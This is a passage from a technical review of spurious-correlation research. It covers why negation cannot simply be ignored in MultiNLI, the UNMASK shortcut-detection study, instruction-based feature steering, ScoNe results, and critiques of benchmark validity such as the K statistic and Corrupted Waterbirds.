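- "not bad": c + b + n > 0

Adding the first and last lines gives 2c + g + b + n > 0. Adding the middle two gives 2c + g + b + n < 0. These can't both be true, so the classifier has to represent the combination "not good" in addition to the individual words.

This makes "not" more like the pedestrian crossing in the driving example, which changes what a neighbour's braking means. A classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy when the bird is clearly visible, but one that ignores "not" gets even clear sentences wrong.

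### What happens when training removes a feature's influence

Joshi and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. For an irrelevant feature, they edited the data so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those were labeled neutral. For a necessary feature, they mostly used lexical overlap. They ran fewer tests on negation, so much of their case about it relies on an analogy.

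In their first experiment, they trained a network only on examples with "!!", balanced so that all labels were equally common, and tested it on examples without "!!". Accuracy was about the same. When they did this with lexical overlap, networks trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones. The two groups require different knowledge. For a high-overlap pair, it may be enough to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while for a low-overlap pair the network may have to know that northern Canada is cold.

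Balancing therefore doesn't make a network perform equally well on examples with and without a necessary feature. For negation, the rare examples often contain difficult constructions such as double negatives, and balancing the labels gives these examples more weight but doesn't add new ones. The experiment is harsher than normal practice, though, because balanced training sets usually include both groups.

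In the second experiment, they erased the feature from the network's internal representation by repeatedly finding and removing a direction that predicts it. Lexical overlap was largely gone after about 300 rounds, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment fell sharply. Erasing "!!" barely reduced accuracy. Erasing negation reduced accuracy much less than erasing overlap did, until accuracy suddenly dropped. These results agree with their account, but hundreds of rounds can also destroy unrelated information in a representation with only 1,024 dimensions.

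The third experiment measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the network after different kinds of training. The score is a compression ratio, and a higher ratio means the feature is easier to recover.

| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
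| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Product of experts and debiased focal loss both give less weight to examples that a shortcut gets right. None of the methods made negation or overlap harder to recover, but two made "!!" much harder to recover. This is expected if the network needs negation to represent phrases like "not good". It also means that finding a feature inside a network does not prove that the network misuses it.

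Their clearest example is an artificial task in which each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers are equal or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label. Yet a classifier that ignored the 2s would be right only 50% of the time, while one that used both conditions could always be right.

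### Can UNMASK tell a shortcut from a word that matters?

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, tries to find shortcuts automatically. GPT-4o, a language model, reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for any word from a list of negations. It produced 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then narrowed these to the ten strongest.

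The next step is the check on existing data, which looks at examples where the cue is present but the correct label isn't the usual one. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, the two networks in the study. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and a second language model labels the new text without knowing the intended answer. If the labels differ, the system tries again or discards the example. For the rest, it calculates:

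effect = probability of the usual label after rewriting − probability before

A cue counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten cues met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of them show the range:

| Cue | Usual label | Average effect (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
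| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | No | No |

Of the ten cues, the last correlates most strongly with its label, and *UNMASK* treats its failure as evidence that a correlation in the data needn't affect the network. But the cue's effect is almost as large as that of negation in general. The test had only 27 usable examples for this cue, compared with 421 for negation, so the test may have been too small.

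How the system removes negation matters more for interpreting the results. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The new hypothesis is still negative and still contradicts the premise. So the test measures whether a classifier responds differently to two wordings of the same negative claim. If it does, the classifier is making a mistake, because the meaning hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that it should ignore "not".

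The classifier might also use negation sensibly but interpret "not" more accurately than "un-". Tan and Blanco (2026) found some evidence for this in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, which tested RoBERTa on questions about passages with negation. The model answered 57.2% correctly when the negation was a single word like "not", and 51.3% when it was part of a word, as in "careless".

*UNMASK* defends its treatment of negation on the grounds that negation, as a surface feature, is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. This is hard to reconcile with the necessity of 0.8 that Joshi and colleagues estimated. For film reviews, *UNMASK* makes the opposite argument, that words such as "terrible" and "superb" are what the task measures. It found no shortcuts among 13 such cues.

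By the same argument, insults should be legitimate evidence that a comment is toxic. Yet on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the system classed words like "idiot" and "stupid" as a shortcut. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, more than removing any other cue did. The rewriting often removed several cues at once, so this is an upper limit for the effect of the insults alone. Some of the drop may be correct, because a rewritten comment can be much milder and still count as toxic. People checked 100 rewritten texts and found that 94 kept their label, but that doesn't settle how much of the drop was correct. *UNMASK* can find words that strongly affect a classifier, but a person still has to decide in which contexts those words should count.

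Attempts to remove the shortcuts also support the distinction between the two kinds of word. The study used the cues to form balanced groups and retrained only BERT's last layer on them. On CivilComments, where most of the cues are mentions of race, religion or sexuality, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. On MultiNLI, with groups based on negation, it fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Retraining the whole network raised it to 68.6%. The worst group has only 87 examples, but the pattern would make sense if a classifier can ignore an identity term by changing a few weights but has to learn new combinations to handle "not".

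### Can instructions change which feature a language model uses?

Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would help, because these models have already learned many constructions and can follow instructions. A developer can use one as a classifier by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, but the examples may fit more than one rule.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, deliberately gave GPT-3 models 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one version, a hypothesis was entailed exactly when it contained no negation word. They then tested the models on 1,200 examples where the two features disagreed, so they could tell from each answer which feature the model had used.

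The table shows how often text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, used the alternative feature instead of entailment. The second column shows how often it did so when instructed to.

| Alternative feature in MultiNLI | Examples only | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 70.7% |
| Government text or telephone call | 39.5% | 80.8% |
| Negation in hypothesis | 34.7% | 63.4% |
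| Length of hypothesis | 27.3% | 34.1% |
| Lexical overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% |

The instruction worked well for the type of text, fairly well for negation, and poorly for length and overlap. Si and colleagues also tried replacing half of the 16 examples with ones that fit only the intended feature. For negation, this raised the score by 0.7 points, compared with 28.7 for the instruction. Davinci, an older model without instruction training, gained only 6.1 points from the negation instruction. On average across all tasks, it used the alternative feature slightly less when instructed to use it.

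More recent work suggests that examples can be more useful than this. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight examples. Both models were more accurate when the examples fitted only one rule than when they fitted several, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. The tasks differ from those of Si and colleagues, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models have improved on negation.

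Developers can also train a model to follow such instructions. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, add phrases to the prompt that tell the model to focus on one feature or ignore another. The training label depends on the phrase:

- With no instruction, or an instruction to ignore the spurious feature, the target is the correct label.
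- With an instruction to focus on the spurious feature, the target is the label that usually goes with it.

The model therefore has to give different answers to the same text. Lamb and colleagues report that this also works for features that didn't appear in training. But their setup assumes that one core feature always determines the correct label, which excludes cases like the blurred bird. And in both studies, the instruction selects a feature for the whole task, whereas with negation the classifier has to work out from each sentence whether the word matters.

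### The closest text tests to a test of switching

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 1,202 pairs of sentences, each written in six versions with up to two negations. "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't entail that he fell off a racehorse. But if he did *not* fall off a horse, he did not fall off a racehorse either, so the negation reverses the answer. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation does not apply to the fall, so the answer is the same as in the first sentence.

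The table compares two simple rules with two models. DeBERTa was trained on standard inference datasets. InstructGPT is text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, used with the best prompt that She and colleagues tried.

| Negations | Rule: ignore negation | Rule: reverse if there is exactly one | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | 82.0% | 99% |
| One, without effect | Right | Wrong | 86.0% | 97% |
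| Two, without effect | Right | Right | 81.5% | 98% |
| Two that cancel out | Right | Right | 91.0% | 89% |
| One that reverses the answer | Wrong | Right | 5.0% | 69% |
| One that reverses it, one without effect | Wrong | Wrong | 5.0% | 43% |

A classifier that ignores "not" and one that counts negations both score 67% overall, so an average can't distinguish them. The separate scores show that DeBERTa behaved almost exactly as if the negations weren't there. InstructGPT did better, but its failures were still mostly in cases where a negation mattered. It could handle negation in another task, where it sensibly completed 92% of a set of short stories whose right ending depended on a "not".

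When She and colleagues added training examples where a single negation reverses the answer, DeBERTa scored 100% on both kinds of reversal but only 8.9% on double negatives that cancel out. When they also added training examples of all six kinds, it scored 100% on every kind, even with nouns that weren't in the training data. So ordinary training can teach a network when a negation should count, if the data cover every context. But the six kinds follow fixed patterns, and real text has many more.

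The most recent results on ScoNe, from September 2026, are for small models. Tan and Blanco trained four models further to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article contains a negation. This raised the ScoNe accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 53.4% to 64.4%. But none of the four reached the 67% that a classifier would get by ignoring negation, so a higher average doesn't show that a model had learned when negation matters. RoBERTa, after training on another inference dataset, scored close to what a classifier that ignores negation would get, with 64.4% on ScoNe and 6.0% on a related test where negation always reverses the answer.

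There seem to be no ScoNe results for the leading models of 2026. These models are far more capable than any model in these tests, so InstructGPT's failures are weak evidence of how they would perform.

There also doesn't seem to be a text counterpart to Corrupted Waterbirds. In such a benchmark, a word would usually appear with one label in training, and the test would include both sentences where the word should count and sentences where it shouldn't. ScoNe has both kinds of test sentence, but its training data has no misleading correlation. The usual text benchmarks have the misleading correlation but treat the cue as something to ignore. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) both use MultiNLI with negation words as the spurious feature. The first also uses Yelp reviews in which Shakespeare's style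 goes with high ratings and Hemingway's with low ones. A classifier is always right to ignore style in those reviews, but it would often be wrong if it ignored every "not" in MultiNLI.

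## Whether the benchmarks measure what they claim

MultiNLI, with negation words as the spurious feature, is a standard benchmark for comparing training methods, as are Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that methods that do well on one benchmark often don't do well on others, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same ability.

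They began with published scores from SubpopBench, a suite of 12 datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, had used it to compare 20 methods, training more than 10,000 networks in the process. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six kinds of surroundings, DFR was second worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six methods, all of which had access to group labels. (LISA trains on blends of examples.)

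| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% |
| IRM | 74.5% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 37.8% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 68.8% | 41.9% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 73.3% | 42.7% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 23.7% |

DFR accounts for much of the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++. Across the 19 methods with published scores on both, the correlation is about −0.15, but it rises to about +0.18 without DFR. The two rankings are therefore close to unrelated.

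NICO++ is also an imprecise test. Its 60 classes and six surroundings make 360 groups, some of which have no training images. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% with no variation between runs, which suggests the worst group has only a few test images. But DFR also had the lowest average accuracy of all, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM, so its failure isn't just bad luck with one small group. DFR needs held-out images from every group, and 360 groups probably leave too few for each. When Yang and colleagues withheld all group labels, so that DFR balanced the classes instead, it came first on both datasets.

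Rankings can also change when researchers repeat an experiment. Bell and colleagues ran 22 methods themselves, and LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%. Group DRO scored 84.8% in their runs, 78.6% in SubpopBench and 91.4% in the original 2019 study.

### Datasets with different problems

Part of the disagreement arises because the datasets don't all contain the same problem. Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious if a feature goes with the label in the training data but not in the test data. By their classification, Waterbirds and CelebA contain such correlations, but MultiNLI, NICO++ and ImageNetBG don't. In MultiNLI, some values of the feature are rare instead. The ImageNetBG test set has backgrounds that never appeared in training, and NICO++ has both problems.

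These differences affect which methods work. Training the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations. It made no difference on datasets where the main problem was rare feature values, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on those where the main problem was unfamiliar surroundings. DFR is a method of this kind, so it should do better on Waterbirds than on NICO++.

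*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Its theory favours methods that use group information when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. Subtle changes that affect many features at once are harder to correct.

### Three requirements and the K statistic

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

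- **Ordinary training must fail.** A network trained with ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Methods must get different scores.** Otherwise the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them.
- **Similar benchmarks must agree.** They should rank methods in a similar order, and dissimilar benchmarks should agree less.

The third requirement needs a way to measure similarity. Counting how often the feature and the label occur together isn't enough, because a network may be unable to use the correlation. For example, a network that receives only grey images can't exploit the colours of digits. Bell and colleagues want a measure that also depends on how easily the network can learn the misleading feature and the intended one. Their statistic compares two networks on the test group where accuracy is lowest:

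K = log(probability of the correct labels according to the reweighted network / probability of the correct labels according to the ordinary network)

Reweighting penalizes a network more during training for relying on the spurious feature. Suppose the worst group contains a waterbird on land. If the reweighted network gives "waterbird" a probability of 80% and the ordinary network gives it 20%, the log ratio for that bird is log 4, or about 1.39. A high K means the correlation makes the task much harder for an ordinary network, while a K near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

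To test the third requirement, Bell and colleagues calculate how strongly the methods' scores on two benchmarks correlate, and how much this correlation falls as the difference in K grows. The last column of the table gives the fall per unit of K, so higher is better. The two columns before it give standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods, worst group | Fall in agreement |
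|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements. ImageNetBG meets none of them, and MultiNLI fails only the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, far from Waterbirds' value, so the third requirement implies that these two benchmarks should disagree.

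Bell and colleagues also built two datasets to check their approach. Citybirds replaces the land and water in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, and it has the same K of 1.32. In the other dataset, the task is to classify pictures as animal or plant, with Asia and Europe as the supposedly spurious feature. A simple classifier couldn't identify the continent better than chance, and K was only 0.22.

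### How far to trust these verdicts

ImageNetBG fails partly because of how SubpopBench uses it. The images come from the collection built for *Noise or Signal*, but SubpopBench has no labels for their backgrounds, so each "group" is just a class. Reweighting therefore changes almost nothing, and its scores in Yang and colleagues' results are exactly the same as ERM's. K would be close to zero even if the networks relied heavily on backgrounds. This version of the dataset is a poor test of spurious correlations, but that isn't evidence against tests that swap the backgrounds.

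The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues warn that K values from an image network and a text network aren't comparable, so they leave the text dataset CivilComments out of a later experiment. Yet they judge MultiNLI by comparing it with all the other benchmarks, most of which contain images. A better reason to be cautious about MultiNLI is that a method shouldn't score well for teaching a classifier to ignore "not". Bell and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers have repurposed MultiNLI, not the dataset itself.

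The third requirement is also somewhat circular. K measures how much reweighting improves on ERM, and the ranked methods include ERM, reweighting and several variants of reweighting. These variants will therefore tend to beat ERM on any dataset with a high K, which makes the rankings on such datasets more alike. Computing K with Group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97), but Group DRO is also one of the ranked methods.

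K was only modestly useful for choosing a method. For each of eight datasets, Bell and colleagues found the valid benchmark with the closest K and used the method that did best on it. This worked at least as well as choosing by average score on five of the eight. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the method chosen by K scored 59.3%, while the method with the best average across all benchmarks scored 58.7%.

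The choice of score also affects how methods compare. Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. On CelebA, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%.

### Why a noisy bird makes the background both useful and harmful

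Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds to check that K responds as it should. K fell when they added noise to the background and rose when they added it to the bird. They say K rose because noise on the bird increases "the utility of the spurious correlation".

Ghosal and colleagues make the same observation about blurred birds but draw the opposite conclusion. When the bird is blurred, Corrupted Waterbirds rewards a classifier for using the background, while K treats this as more harmful.

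The difference comes from which birds each score counts. K uses the worst group, which in Waterbirds is normally the birds on the wrong background. Corrupted Waterbirds leaves those birds out of its score if they are blurred.

An invented example puts both on one scale. Suppose nobody can recognize the birds, and 95% of them had the matching background in training. The ordinary network gives 95% probability to the label that goes with the background, and the reweighted network gives 50% to each label. The last column is the average, over all the birds, of the log ratio from K's formula. A positive number favours the network that ignores the background.

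| Birds on the wrong background | Accuracy, follows background | Accuracy, guesses | Average log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as Corrupted Waterbirds scores them) | 100% | 50% | −0.64 |
| 5% (as in training) | 95% | 50% | −0.49 |
| 50% (backgrounds carry no information) | 50% | 50% | +0.83 |
| 100% (as K scores them) | 0% | 50% | +2.30 |

Both readings are correct for the birds they cover. Following the background gives higher accuracy as long as fewer than half of the unreadable birds are on the wrong background. The log ratio changes sign earlier, at about 22%, because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A developer whose users photograph wild birds in their usual habitats probably has data close to the second row and should want the classifier to use the background, but a developer who expects the correlation between bird and background to disappear or reverse should not want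 this.

The two experiments differ in other ways. Bell and colleagues' noise leaves the bird's outline visible, so a good classifier may still recognize it. Each of their datasets has a single level of noise, whereas Corrupted Waterbirds mixes clear and blurred birds. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether one network can treat clear and blurred birds differently.

Recent results for text show that the choice between IRM and ERM depends on how often shortcuts reverse in deployment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared the two methods on three datasets with three kinds of shortcut each. IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM while the shortcut held, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when it reversed. These ranges imply that the share of reversed cases above which IRM is the better choice lies between 4% and 63%, depending on the dataset and shortcut.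 A benchmark that tests only reversed shortcuts would rank IRM above ERM in all nine settings.

### Tests that contain no harmful shift

In some benchmarks, the correlation they are meant to test never becomes misleading. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) look for this problem in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* by comparing many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on new data. If a useful shortcut stopped working in the new data, models that relied on it would do well on the familiar data and badly on the new data. But on most of the leading datasets they examined, the two accuracies rise together, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". They conclude that these datasets can't measure robustness to spurious correlations.

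Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, which include PACS and Camelyon17. This fits Gupta and colleagues' caveat about the benchmarks they used for ICRM.

In some datasets, averaging may hide the harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. These examples sometimes made up more than half of the test set. A search of this kind could turn up some examples by chance, but the subsets were also semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

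Averaging would be especially misleading in a test of switching, because a single average could hide trade-offs such as the one Ying and colleagues found between clear and degraded objects.

### What a valid test of switching would need

Bell and colleagues' first requirement has to be stricter, so that classifiers that always use the background and classifiers that always ignore it both fail, as they do in Corrupted Waterbirds.

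A test that a ResNet-50 failed in 2023 may also be too easy for newer models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that CLIP does well on standard benchmarks without further training, possibly because its training data included similar or identical images. For a more precise test, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting with networks that haven't been trained on labelled images and using several test domains.

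Corrupted Waterbirds partly meets the second requirement. The five published scores have a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, about the same as for Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' study. But the three methods with context information are practically tied, so the benchmark can't be used to rank them. The differences between methods also depend on the amount of training data. With 500 training examples of coloured digits, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* found a gap of 5.5 points between ERM and the best method that received colour images. With 2,000 examples, the gap was only 1.5 points.

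The way researchers select the final network can matter more than such differences. Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network with the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15 points compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points. When testing whether networks switch features between contexts, the validation score should include both contexts, or the selection may favour networks that always ignore the background.

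Nobody can check the third requirement yet because there is only one such image benchmark. Blurring some of the birds in Citybirds would be an easy way to make a second, but it would use the same birds, so a third dataset with different objects would be more convincing. K can't measure how similar these tests are because it covers only one group. Researchers could calculate the same log ratio separately for clear birds on the wrong background and blurred birds on the right one. If the test requires switching, the first should be positive and the second negative.

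Comparing benchmarks also requires many methods or models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found that the correlation between two benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. Two benchmarks could also agree simply because both measure general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another. A switching score should therefore measure something beyond a network's ordinary accuracy.

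The test should also include every combination of context, feature and label, even blurred birds on the wrong background. Reporting accuracy for each of the eight combinations would let developers weight the results to match their deployment. With 500 images per combination, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 2 points. Waterbirds has enough birds for this if each bird appears in four versions, clear and blurred, on land and on water.

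*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that researchers who select photographs of faces by age and gender can't ensure that skin tone and other attributes stay balanced. Artificial images are easier to balance than real photographs, but they can contain traces that reveal the context. If the damage is always the same blur, a network may learn to use the background whenever it detects that blur, and fail to do so in fog or darkness. Training with one kind of damage and testing with another would expose this. The damage also mustn't reveal the label, which researchers could check by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the amount of blur alone.

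Real images often contain several misleading features at once. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticizes Waterbirds for testing only the background. A network could learn when to use the background and still rely on a branch or a person when it shouldn't. Adding a second misleading feature would make the test more realistic, but it would double the number of groups to 16.
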